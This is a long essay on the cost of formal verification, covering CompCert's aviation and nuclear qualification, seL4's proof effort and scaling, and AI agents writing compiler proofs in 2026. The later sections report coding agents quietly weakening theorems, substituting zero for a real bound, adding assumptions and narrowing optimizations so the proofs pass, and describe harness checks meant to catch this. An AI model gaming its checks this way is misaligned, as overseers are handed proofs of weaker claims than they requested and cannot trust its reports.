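In the talk *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?*, Leroy (2014) described the reactions he had met in the aircraft industry. His summary was that "a formal verification is not a certification". He advised against telling such an audience, for example, that proof gives stronger guarantees than testing, because they reply that "our avionics software has no known flaws". They respond better to the argument that a proof might save money on unit tests or save time on retesting after a change. Even interested listeners then ask for the certification plan.

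Aviation authorities such as the American FAA and the European EASA approve airborne software under the DO-178C standard. It sets levels of assurance, from A for the most critical software to D. For each level, it lists requirements and the checks a team must carry out. It doesn't prescribe a programming language or any other technology. A team gets certification credit for a software tool's results only if the tool is qualified.

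DO-330 is the companion document on qualifying tools. Qualification is meant to show that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. How much a team has to show depends on the damage the tool could do. Under criterion 1, the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Under criterion 2, the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. Criterion 3 covers all other tools that could miss an error but not insert one. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), and TQL-1 is the strictest.

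| Tool falls under | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A compiler falls under criterion 1 because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. A compiler used for level A software therefore has to meet the strictest tool qualification level (TQL). A program that only analyses source code needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5.

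The third document, DO-333, is a supplement on when a proof or a formal analysis can replace tests. One objective matters especially for a compiler. If a team has proved a property of its C code, it must also show that the property still holds for the machine code the processor runs, which is what CompCert's theorem is about.

CompCert's Coq development still fits DO-178C only partly. Leroy matched the Coq definitions with some of the "requirements" that DO-178C expects, and the proofs with a verification activity. He thought this mapping plausible "at first sight", then listed what it left out.

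Part of the gap comes from the trusted base. Leroy reported that the industry was highly suspicious of Coq's translation to OCaml, and he expected that someone would have to review the generated code by hand. Some of the unproved front-end is also hard to specify independently. C lets a programmer write the words of a declaration, such as `static`, `inline`, `const` and `long`, in any order, and the compiler has to interpret them. Any exact description of how to do that is more or less the program itself, so there is no separate specification to prove the program against.

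Other gaps come from how DO-178C expects people to work. The standard requires every piece of a program to trace to a requirement, with no additional functionality. A proof that the compiler preserves behaviour can't show that the compiler added no dead code, because dead code never affects behaviour. Conventional practice also separates development from verification, preferably in different teams, whereas a good mathematician defines something and immediately proves facts about it. Leroy thought even the random testing had no value for certification, although he used Csmith himself to compare CompCert's interpreter, its compiler and GCC.

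In the same talk he called the question "very hypothetical". He said that nobody had ever tried to qualify a C compiler and that doing so might not be economically viable.

### Emergency generators first

The first success came in the nuclear industry, under different rules. MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines for the emergency generators that may have to keep a nuclear power station's cooling systems running if the grid fails. In 2017 the company qualified CompCert for the engines' control software under IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear plants, and IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety.

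Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Experience on Integrating and Qualifying a Formally Verified Optimizing Compiler*, explain how. Several of them worked for MTU or AbsInt, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their account is specific. MTU accepts a critical tool on three grounds: the maker developed it in a structured way, users have had good experience with it, and tests or other checks confirm that it works. CompCert's proof mainly supports the third, and even there MTU needed additional evidence from other sources.

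It did so by splitting the route from C file to executable into stages. GCC preprocessed the code, and MTU validated this step with a test suite tailored to the C features its programmers were allowed to use. The proof covered compilation, and a publicly available test suite covered the parts of parsing outside the proof. GCC also assembled and linked the code, and Valex then checked the result. Another AbsInt tool, Astrée, analysed the source code for run-time errors, since the theorem applies only to programs that have none. MTU then had to qualify Astrée and Valex too, using the same strategy.

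MTU went to this trouble partly because the old compiler was a nuisance. New bugs turned up sporadically, and each one required an evaluation and eventually changes to code and review checklists. When the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could either pay for continued checks or qualify a newer version at its own expense.

CompCert also reduced the calculated worst-case load on the processor by about 28% and the worst-case use of stack memory by around 40%. These figures overstate CompCert's advantage as a compiler, because MTU had run the old one with all optimization turned off so that engineers could trace the machine code back to the source. But they are a fair measure of how much the proof helped MTU, which had not been willing to use optimized code without it.

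### The ATR qualification and the eighteen years before it

Aviation took nine years longer. Leroy and several co-authors published a paper on compiling flight-control software with CompCert in February 2012. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprops. AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it "a huge effort". The project also says this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from the use of a compiler. That is the developers' own claim, though it fits Leroy's 2014 remark that nobody had attempted this.

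AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that CompCert supports the objective of showing that properties carry over from source code to object code, even with optimizations on. A team that has formally verified its source code can therefore skip certain object-code tests otherwise needed to show that the program meets its low-level requirements and is robust. The credit doesn't extend to verifying the source code, which the team still has to do. The announcement mentions a Qualification Support Kit meant to reduce the cost for later customers, but doesn't give the number of tests removed or the cost of the qualification.

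CompCert took nine years from its first public release to reach a nuclear plant and eighteen to earn certification credit in aviation, while the original proof took about five. After the release, the team also proved the parser, added support for more processors and widened the range of C that the compiler accepts, and according to Leroy, nobody was trying to qualify a C compiler in 2014. None of the published person-year figures seem to include qualification work. Kästner and colleagues give six person-years in 2018, the same number that Leroy gave in 2014.

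A faster proof would have shortened only the first part of this history. MTU required a record of good experience with users, which takes time to build however many people work on the project. An aircraft maker also wants to know that the compiler will still be supported in ten years, which a research institute can't easily promise. A company took over sales and support in 2014, while Leroy and his colleagues kept developing the compiler, and this probably mattered a great deal.

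The project also had to survive until someone wanted the certification credit. Public money paid for its early years, and later it had customers. The team has put out about forty releases since 2008, never more than a year apart, and many include repairs to keep the proofs working with new versions of Coq. That upkeep was worthwhile because the theorem is about C and the processors that run it, which changed slowly enough for a proof begun around 2005 to be useful to an aircraft maker in 2026. MTU's programmers were still writing in the 1999 version of C, which they preferred because its deficiencies were well understood, and compiling for the PowerPC, the processor Leroy had started with. AI developers replace their models far more often than that.

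## The seL4 kernel and how proof effort grows with size

CompCert's developers could prove each pass of the compiler correct separately. An operating-system kernel is harder to divide, because its parts share data that any of them could damage. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It divides memory between programs, switches the processor from one to another, and passes messages between them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The team also recorded how it spent its time, which makes seL4 the best available evidence on how proof effort grows.

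### Three descriptions of one kernel

CompCert's specification fits in a sentence, but seL4's is 4,900 lines long because it has to describe what each call to the kernel does.

The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what the kernel does, the executable specification defines how it does it, and the C code is the kernel that people run. A tool produced the executable specification by translating a Haskell prototype into Isabelle.

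The scheduler, which decides which thread (one running strand of a program) the processor runs next, shows how the abstract and executable specifications differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

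A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. The team showed this with a simulation argument like the one for register allocation, but started from the lower level because the higher one leaves choices open. They proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

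Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never enters an infinite loop, whatever requests a buggy or malicious program makes. In 2009 the team assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Klein and colleagues concede that the kernel may still have any bugs its specification has, but argue that the specification is shorter than the code (a third of the size in the same notation) and simpler to reason about.

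### Why invariants took most of the time

An invariant is a statement that holds before and after every kernel call. For example, if the scheduler keeps its threads in a list where each entry points to the next and previous ones, an invariant might be that these pointers agree. Klein and colleagues had to prove such a statement for the entire kernel, since any operation that writes through a pointer might break the list. They proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, which took about 80% of the effort of relating the two specifications.

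The hardest invariants concern deletion. seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that give their holder a right over a particular object, such as a page of memory. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects inside. It does this by reading one pointer, which shows whether the block's capability has any "children" in a tree that records which capability came from which. One invariant is that every object in use has a capability somewhere. Another is that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. So if the block's capability has no children, no capability to an object inside the block exists, and none of those objects is in use. Justifying this test requires invariants that cover every capability in the system.

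The team designed the kernel to keep such arguments manageable. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them at a few chosen points. The C code contains no `goto` and no calls through function pointers, and it never takes the address of a local variable. These choices made the kernel less responsive. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) put the worst-case delay before the kernel handles an interrupt at 481 microseconds, about ten times what they thought achievable. Checking for interrupts at more points would shorten the delay, but each new point would add invariants, most of them hard to prove.

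### Settling the figures

The proof took about 20 person-years. According to the 2009 paper, about 9 went into frameworks, libraries and improvements to the proof tools, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Relating the two specifications took 8 of the 11, and relating the C code to the executable specification took slightly less than 3.

Some sources give 22 person-years, which may or may not include developing the kernel. The 2014 article adds 2.2 person-years for designing and programming the kernel to 20.5 for the proof, for a total of 22.7. A slide by Heiser (2009), a member of the team, lists 12 for verification and 10 for frameworks, for a total of 22 without the kernel's development. The team calls its figures for the original proof rough, conservative estimates, so the difference matters little.

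The seL4 proof relating the two specifications has 110,000 lines of Isabelle, and the proof about the C code has 55,000. Frameworks, libraries and generated proofs bring the total to 200,000. A figure of 100,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C is probably a rounded count of the larger proof alone.

Klein and colleagues expected verifying a second kernel to take less effort because the tools already existed. They estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including the kernel itself. They compared this with a standard estimate of 4 person-years for building a kernel of this size with conventional methods and no proof.

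The 2009 paper also compares the project's costs with those of security certification, but it overstates the certification costs tenfold. It gives an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high grade under the Common Criteria, or $87 million for seL4, and Heiser's slides repeat that total beside $6 million for the proof. The 2014 article corrects the rule to $1,000 per line and calls the original figure an embarrassing typo. At the corrected rate, conventional certification would cost $8.7 million, about 45% more than the proof.

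Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or changes made in one place and forgotten in another. None was a deep flaw, because the team had already removed those while relating the two specifications.

### What the later proofs cost

After 2009 the team proved further theorems. The efforts below come from the 2014 article.

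| Later proof | What it establishes | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast path | A faster route for common messages is correct | 5 person-months |
| Integrity | No program can change data without permission | 7.4 person-months |
| Confidentiality | No program can learn another's data without permission, with some exceptions | 40.7 person-months |
| Binary code | The compiled machine code behaves as the C code does | 2 person-years |
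| Capability model | The kernel correctly implements a simpler model of who holds which rights | 2 person-years |

Proving integrity took little effort because the team proved it about the abstract specification and used refinement to transfer the result to the C code. They estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken ten times as long.

Confidentiality doesn't carry over so easily, because wherever the abstract specification leaves a choice open, the code might make that choice in a way that depends on a secret. The team therefore had to remove the choices that programs could observe and then repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. The theorem doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it requires a configuration in which only the timer can interrupt the processor.

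The binary proof used a different method from CompCert's to remove the C compiler from the trusted base. The team kept GCC, an ordinary compiler, and used automatic tools to check that its output for this one program matches the C code. They found no compiler errors, only small differences in how the C code was interpreted.

### The cost of change

Each change to the kernel can invalidate part of the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes several changes and the proof work that followed. Small optimizations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new call that bundled a short sequence of existing calls took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify.

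Larger additions require far more proof work. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, they changed about 12% of the Haskell prototype and added another 37%. Repairing and extending the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time they had spent on verification until then.

Adding reply capabilities took the most proof effort of any change for its size. A reply capability is a token that lets a program answer a message once. The kernel creates it when the program receives the message and deletes it after use. The change touched less than 5% of the code, but it made the kernel create and delete capabilities in the middle of passing a message. Previously, the kernel had done so only under carefully controlled conditions. The team had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code, and they did not hold on some of them. The team had to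 change several invariants and prove each of these again for the whole kernel. This took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

That percentage implies an original effort of about 6 person-years, so it must refer to the proof at the time and not to the full 20 person-years. Even so, a change to a twentieth of the code took at least half as much proof work as one that added more than a third to its size. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to the proof work needed when a change breaks an invariant.

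Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to random testing, sees this as an example of a problem that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis raised in 1979. They argued that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. The work on seL4 suggests they were too pessimistic, since most of the proof remained usable even after the reply capability was added. But they were right that maintenance takes continuing effort. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the seL4 proofs had passed 600,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C.

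### Proof size against statement size

None of these figures shows how much effort it would take to verify a kernel ten times as large. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a pattern in 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which a large proof is built. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other Isabelle projects, one on a language similar to Java and the other on programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true.

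For each lemma they counted the distinct definitions needed to state it and the lines needed to prove it. In all six projects the number of lines grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions:

```
lines of proof  ≈  k × (size of statement)²
```

Proof length grows roughly with the square of the statement's size, so doubling the statement makes the proof about four times as long. The constant k varied widely between projects, so a curve fitted to one project can't predict the length of proofs in another.

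How well the curve fits depends on how one measures the size of a statement. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. With statements counted as written, R² ranged from 0.154 to 0.845. People often state a lemma in more detail than it needs, so the researchers also left out any definition that the proof never uses. R² then ranged from 0.73 to 0.937. This correction is reasonable, but one can calculate it exactly only after finishing the proof. It may also make the fit look slightly better than it is, because a longer proof has more opportunities to use each definition.

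The quadratic pattern doesn't hold for mathematics in general. Blanchette and others applied the same method to the public archive of Isabelle proofs. Klein and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the quadratic curve fitted well in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verification was especially common among the entries that fitted.

Invariants probably explain why proof effort grows faster than the kernel. If a kernel has 100 operations and 100 invariants, there are 10,000 cases in which an operation might break an invariant. Doubling the kernel's size might double both numbers, giving 40,000 cases. Many will be trivial, and Isabelle can prove some of them automatically, but people have to prove the rest.

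### From a lemma to a whole program

The relation concerns lemmas within a project, so Klein and colleagues combine it with two other findings to apply it to whole programs. In seL4, the size of the specification for each kernel call rises in proportion to the size of its C code, and the effort of writing a proof rises in proportion to the proof's length. Together, the three results suggest that effort grows with the square of program size. The researchers caution that the three studies measured different things, and that nobody had shown that the size of a lemma's statement correlates with the size of a system's specification.

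microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) takes the step with less caution, and concludes that proof size should grow with the square of specification size. The essay uses this to argue against comparing proof-to-code ratios between projects, on the ground that a ratio is only meaningful when the two quantities grow in proportion. That warning is sound even if the exact curve is uncertain. A ratio of 23 for a kernel of 8,700 lines says little about the ratio for one of 87,000.

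Two cases suggest that proof effort can grow more slowly than quadratically. The seL4 team added 37% to the Haskell prototype with 32% more proof effort, including repairs to the old proofs, whereas quadratic growth would have meant about 88% more. The earlier work probably included learning and preparation that the team didn't have to repeat. Between 2009 and 2014, CompCert's compiler code grew by a factor of about 2.5, while its proofs grew by a factor of about 2.2. Two cases can't overturn a study of 15,018 lemmas, but they concern whole systems, which an estimate of proof effort needs to cover.

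Other proofs by human teams don't settle how proof effort grows with size, because their reported sizes are in different units. The figures below come from Trustworthy Systems and the team's 2014 article.

| Project | What people set out to prove | Reported size or effort |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Secure Unix, late 1970s | A kernel meets its specification | 5 person-years for 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs |
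| KIT, 1989 | A highly simplified kernel is correct | 320 lines of assembly-style instructions |
| A separation kernel for an embedded device, 2006–2008 | The kernel keeps data apart, with a pen-and-paper argument linking the proof to the code | 3,000 lines of code |
| Verisoft, around 2009 | A whole system is correct, from the processor to the applications, with some proofs unfinished | About 245,000 proof steps |
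| Four colour theorem | Four colours are enough for any map | About 60,000 lines of proof |

The UCLA team also found that most of the work went into invariants. Simplifications made for the proof slowed the kernel they verified by about a factor of ten, a slowdown that seL4 avoided.

### A million lines

The estimates below are for proving that a conventional program of a million lines, about 115 times the size of seL4, meets its specification. They start from either the 11 person-years that the seL4 team spent on its proof or the 6 that it forecast for a repeat.

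| How effort grows | Starting from 6 person-years | Starting from 11 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 690 | 1,260 |
| With the square of size, in ten independent parts | 7,900 | 14,500 |
| With the square of size, undivided | 79,000 | 145,000 |

A hundred people could do 690 person-years of work in about seven years, which is expensive but imaginable for something important. The undivided quadratic case would take a thousand people 79 years. These figures are for people writing proofs by hand. AI agents verified the small kernel xv6 in 102 days in 2026, and they may need much less human time. But even if they cut the labour to a hundredth, the undivided case would take 790 person-years.

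The estimated effort depends mainly on whether the program can be split into independent parts. If effort grows with the square of size, splitting the program into m equal, independent parts divides the total by m. With 115 parts, each the size of seL4, the quadratic rule gives 690 person-years, the same as the linear rule.

The split works only if the proof of each part depends on a short list of facts about the others, and that list stays the same while people work. CompCert comes close, since its passes share only the definitions of its intermediate languages. seL4 doesn't, because an invariant about one structure constrains every operation that could reach that structure. Donaldson quotes an experience report by members of the seL4 project, which found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable". The team did divide the work, but only by designing proof methods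 for that purpose.

Proof effort also depends on the number of interfaces between parts. A chain of 115 parts has 114 interfaces, but if every part can affect every other, there are 6,555. At one person-month per interface, an invented but modest figure, these alone would take about another 546 person-years.

Most existing programs would fare worse than this. The CompCert and seL4 teams wrote their programs to suit the proofs, and seL4's programmers gave up several common features of C. A typical million-line program was written over many years by people who had no such aim. It would need restructuring before most of the proof work, and none of the estimates above include that restructuring.

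The program would also need an abstract specification, about 560,000 lines for a million lines of C at seL4's ratio, and someone would have to judge whether it describes what the users want. Klein and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest proving shorter properties about the specification, as they did with integrity. That helps where such a property exists and captures what people care about.

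Maintenance would add to the proof effort every year. If one change to a million-line program had the same relative effect as the reply capability, it would require 17% of the original effort, or about 117 person-years on the lowest estimate. Strict boundaries between parts therefore matter as much for maintaining a proof as for writing one, because they would keep most changes from spreading that far.

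To limit proof effort, the seL4 team leaves most of a large system unverified. The kernel keeps programs apart, so a designer can put the critical functions in small components and verify only those. Klein and colleagues describe an autonomous Boeing helicopter that ran this way, with Linux in a separate compartment. Professional attackers who had full control of the Linux compartment could not break out of it or harm the rest of the system, though they had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles. The researchers acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't prove security. The isolation theorem also doesn't make Linux correct, so the approach works only if the helicopter can fly safely when everything in that compartment is wrong.

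## Compiler proofs written by AI agents

The estimates for a million-line program assumed that people write the proofs. Researchers have tried for years to automate that work with machine learning, and in 2026 AI agents became good at it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. To write a proof, it edits proof files, runs the proof assistant and reads the errors.

### The proof-writing loop

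*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a simple version of the loop. Its system, Aria, gives a lemma's name to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent not specialized for proofs. The agent reads the file that states the lemma, looks for similar lemmas nearby, and writes a complete proof. Rocq then runs the proof one step at a time. If a step fails, Aria returns the line number, the error message and the open goal (what remained to be proved at that point). The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times, and can still see its earlier attempts.

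Suppose the lemma is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and the agent uses the assumption P at a step where the open goal is Q. If the agent sees the failing line and the open goal, it can tell that it picked the wrong assumption, rather than having to guess why the proof failed. Some tactics never finish, so Aria also stops any step that runs longer than 300 seconds and reports where it got stuck.

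Rocq's kernel checks an agent's proof like any other, so a wrong proof can't get through this loop. But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is still the one people wanted. The toy compiler's theorem covers every expression e. If an agent changed it to cover only expressions without multiplication, Rocq would accept a proof of the new theorem even if the compiler translated multiplication incorrectly.

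An agent that can edit the file can weaken a lemma in this way, delete it, or assume it as an axiom. Aria therefore blocks edits that add axioms or placeholders for missing proofs, and after each attempt it checks that the target lemma is still there and unchanged. This protection works only if someone has already written the right statement, so when the agent writes the statements too, a person has to read them.

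### From a fifth of the theorems to all of them

Earlier systems used the model only to suggest individual proof steps, called tactics. Proverbot9001, from 2020, learned from human proofs to predict the next tactic and searched through the possibilities. COPRA, from 2024, prompted a general language model for tactics and backtracked from dead ends. The table gives their results as Kan and colleagues report them, next to Aria's from July 2026. Rango, from 2025, is another step-by-step system. In October, *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented an agent of the same name specialized for Rocq.

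| System | Year | Test set | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001, without an automatic solver | 2020 | 501 theorems from CompCert | 19.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118 of the CompCert theorems | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 theorems from CoqStoq | 32.0% |
| Aria | 2026 | 4,257 lemmas from Iris | 100% |
| RAIN | 2026 | A sample from CoqStoq | 90.3% |

The improvement is clearly large, but the rise from 19.4% to 100% doesn't measure its size because the two scores come from different test sets. Iris is a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, and its proofs are reputed to be harder than CompCert's. Aria has no published score on CompCert. The CoqStoq figures are easier to compare because both come from the same collection of open-source Rocq projects, which includes CompCert, although RAIN's figure covers only a sample of it. Aria also proved all 318 lemmas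 of a CoqStoq project on which earlier systems had proved barely one in eight.

Aria solved 79.2% of the Iris lemmas on the first attempt, and no lemma needed more than 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of a little over five minutes per lemma, though the slowest took 4.7 hours.

However, Aria's test began after people had already done an important part of the work. The developers of Iris had chosen the definitions, split the theory into 4,257 provable statements and put them in a workable order. In CompCert's register allocation, most of the thought went into a similar choice, that of the right relation, and the remaining steps were routine.

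### Could the agent have remembered the proofs?

Iris has been public since 2015, so its proofs were probably in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues kept the agent from looking them up by cutting off its access to the internet and the project's version history. They argue that the agent didn't recall the proofs from training either, because its proofs differ from the published ones except where a lemma has a trivial one-line proof.

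That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who has read a proof can rely on it while writing it out in their own words. In the example that Kan and colleagues print, the agent's first version is longer than the human proof but takes much the same route. However, there are few other ways to prove that lemma.

They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from three files that nobody had yet ported to the Lean version of Iris. The agent proved them all in under two hours, 90.3% on the first attempt. There were no Lean proofs of these lemmas to memorize, so the test rules out copying text and shows that the method works with a second proof assistant. But the agent may have been translating existing Rocq proofs of the same mathematics, so the test doesn't show that it can find an argument nobody has published.

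Zhou and colleagues have better evidence about memorization. They ran RAIN on a repository published after RAIN's language model was released, and the system still proved over 90% of the theorems. This is only one repository, but memorization seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the high scores.

### Long proofs and the seL4 lemmas

Results on seL4 are lower, partly because researchers have used smaller models. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems kept out of its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

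An average success rate like this can hide a much lower rate on long proofs. Zhou and colleagues cite another seL4 prover that succeeds on 77% of theorems overall but only about 20% of those whose human-written proofs are longer than ten lines. Long proofs take up a disproportionate share of a project's effort, so a prover that handles 77% of the theorems saves less than 77% of the work.

The choice of model matters most for long proofs. Kan and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with the open model Kimi K2.6, which also proved all 40 lemmas in a file of short proofs but took about seven times as long. Kimi K2.6 often used up all its retries on lemmas that needed more than about fifty lines. Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

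### One pass of the CertiCoq compiler

The four-day compiler proof mentioned earlier is a different kind of test, because nobody had finished that proof before. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote it in February. The compiler, CertiCoq, translates Rocq's own programming language into C or WebAssembly. The proof covers a pass that names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes "let a be `g(x)`, let b be `f(a)`, return b".

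Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had already written a correctness proof by hand for CertiCoq's alternative to this pass. That proof took several months and has 5,294 lines. Paraskevopoulou told the agent to follow its structure. The agent's proof has 7,783 lines, and its saved versions span about 96 hours. It is longer partly because the passes differ and partly because the agent was wordy.

Paraskevopoulou wrote almost none of the proof, but she decided the order of work, explained how the two passes correspond, and reviewed the results. Near the end, she fixed two tactics by hand. She had first asked the agent to finish an abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines, but it made little progress until she started again with the template. The agent sometimes worked alone for hours and completed whole cases of the proof. Paraskevopoulou was also doing other work and kept no log of her hours, so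 the human effort is unknown.

One of Paraskevopoulou's corrections concerned the same difficulty as in the toy compiler, where the proof only worked once the statement covered every piece of code p that might run afterwards. The agent's first version of the CertiCoq theorem had no such p. Although the agent could fill in a great many steps, it corrected the theorem only after she pointed out that the induction required a stronger statement.

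The agent also weakened a theorem without saying so. The older proof handles programs that run forever by showing that if the source program uses up a given budget of steps, the compiled program also uses up a budget at least as large. This fails for the new pass because a compiled program can take fewer steps than its source. Applying one variable to another, for example, takes three steps in the source language but only two after compilation. When the agent hit this obstacle, it removed the condition on the budget from the theorem and filled in zero where a real value belonged. Paraskevopoulou caught the change while proving the top-level theorem. The agent found the counterexample but no way around it, so the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate, whereas CompCert's also covers programs that run forever.

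Templates save human experts time too, as in CompCert's port to ARM processors, which progressed at roughly 290 lines a day. The CertiCoq proof grew by about 1,950 lines a day, nearly seven times as fast, though the difference is smaller after allowing for its wordiness. But the human was mostly absent while the CertiCoq proof was being written. One of the report's authors, an expert working alone, had earlier tried to write it by hand. Even with the older proof as a template, he or she set the work aside because it was too complex and took too much time.

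### When there is no template

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a harder case. CertiGC, a verified garbage collector, reclaims memory that a program no longer uses. It sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones. The original proof relied on the invariant that no old object points to a younger one. This became false when the developers allowed programs to modify existing objects, so the old proof could not serve as a template.

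OpenAI's agent Codex proposed requiring instead that every pointer from an old object to a younger one appear in a special list. Wang judged that this was the right condition, and Codex used it throughout the proof. The work took 59.3 hours of agent time and 415 human prompts, or one prompt for every eight or nine minutes the agent was active. It also built on more than a year of human groundwork.

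Two days after Rocq accepted the main theorem, an audit found that the collector's specification still assumed the old, false invariant. People had written that assumption into the specification long before the agent was involved. Every proof was valid, but the specification covered only programs that never used the new feature.

### Axon, a compiler written entirely by an agent

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a whole compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean, along with its proofs, in 34 days. Of the 38,188 lines, 30,997 are theorems and proofs. Rinard supervised the work but did not read the verified code, since the proofs made that unnecessary.

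The language, loosely based on Fortran, is deliberately small. Its variables hold integers, floating-point numbers, truth values, or one-dimensional arrays of these, and programs can't define procedures. On a standard set of numerical programs, Axon's code took on average 2.18 times as long to run as code from an ordinary Fortran compiler at its second optimization level.

The theorems cover programs that halt, run forever, divide by zero or go outside an array. One also guarantees that the compiler produces code for every well-formed program, so a compiler that rejects everything would not satisfy it. The basic translation has a full proof. Instead of being proved, each optimization produces a certificate that describes how the new program corresponds to the old one, and a verified checker inspects the certificate.

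The agent spent most of its time searching for proofs. When a proof got difficult, the agent tended to weaken the theorem's conclusion, add assumptions, or leave part of the proof open and explain why that was acceptable.

### What a proof costs compared with a check

Leroy had to choose between proving an optimization correct and checking its output, and his line counts suggested that checking took less work. Agents make it practical to implement the same optimization both ways and measure the difference. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code do this with three optimizations in Axon.

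| Optimization | Agent time, output checked | Agent time, proved | Ratio | Supervisor's prompts, checked and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 19.9 | 1 and 21 |
| Also remove assignments whose value the program never reads | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7.6 | 7 and 37 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 8.3 | 15 and 59 |

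The checker sometimes rejected valid work or ran too slowly, and improving it meant updating its proof. Those updates took almost four hours, and including them lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. These ratios still exclude the work of building the checker, about 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof, because Axon already had one. A team starting from nothing would save less time on its first few optimizations than on later ones.

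The agent also kept trying to make the proved versions do less. When asked to remove unreachable instructions, it first replaced them with "halt" to avoid reasoning about instructions changing position. For useless assignments, it handled only three of the nine kinds, and it counted an assignment as useless only if nothing anywhere in the program read the variable. Rinard had to notice each restriction and ask the agent to remove it. A correctness theorem can't prevent such restrictions, because even an optimization that does nothing preserves the program's behaviour.

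Running time also increased for a similar reason. The agent chose simple lists and repeated sweeps through the program because they are easy to reason about. On the slowest test program, the proved version of constant replacement took almost ten times as long as the unproved version and its check combined. The proved version was faster on the smallest programs because it had no check to run.

Even so, the three proofs together took about 24 hours of agent time. Rinard thinks full verification is feasible for optimizations this simple, and he expects the gap to be larger for harder ones such as register allocation.

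### What later testing found in Axon

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, July 2026) describes tests of the parts of Axon that the proofs assume are correct. Rinard had a coding agent write a tool that generates random sequences of processor instructions, runs each one on a real processor and in Axon's mathematical model of the processor, and compares the results. In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect.

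There were few causes. The printer, which turns the compiler's output into assembly text and had not been proved correct, used a fixed register in some instructions regardless of which register the compiler had chosen. The processor model also had errors, including comparing floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which puts negative numbers in reverse order. The correctness proofs were about this model, so for these comparisons they did not apply to the real processor.

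CompCert did much better in the six CPU-years of random tests by Yang and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Axon, because Yang's team tested CompCert on whole C programs, whereas Rinard's sequences included combinations of instructions that Axon might never produce.

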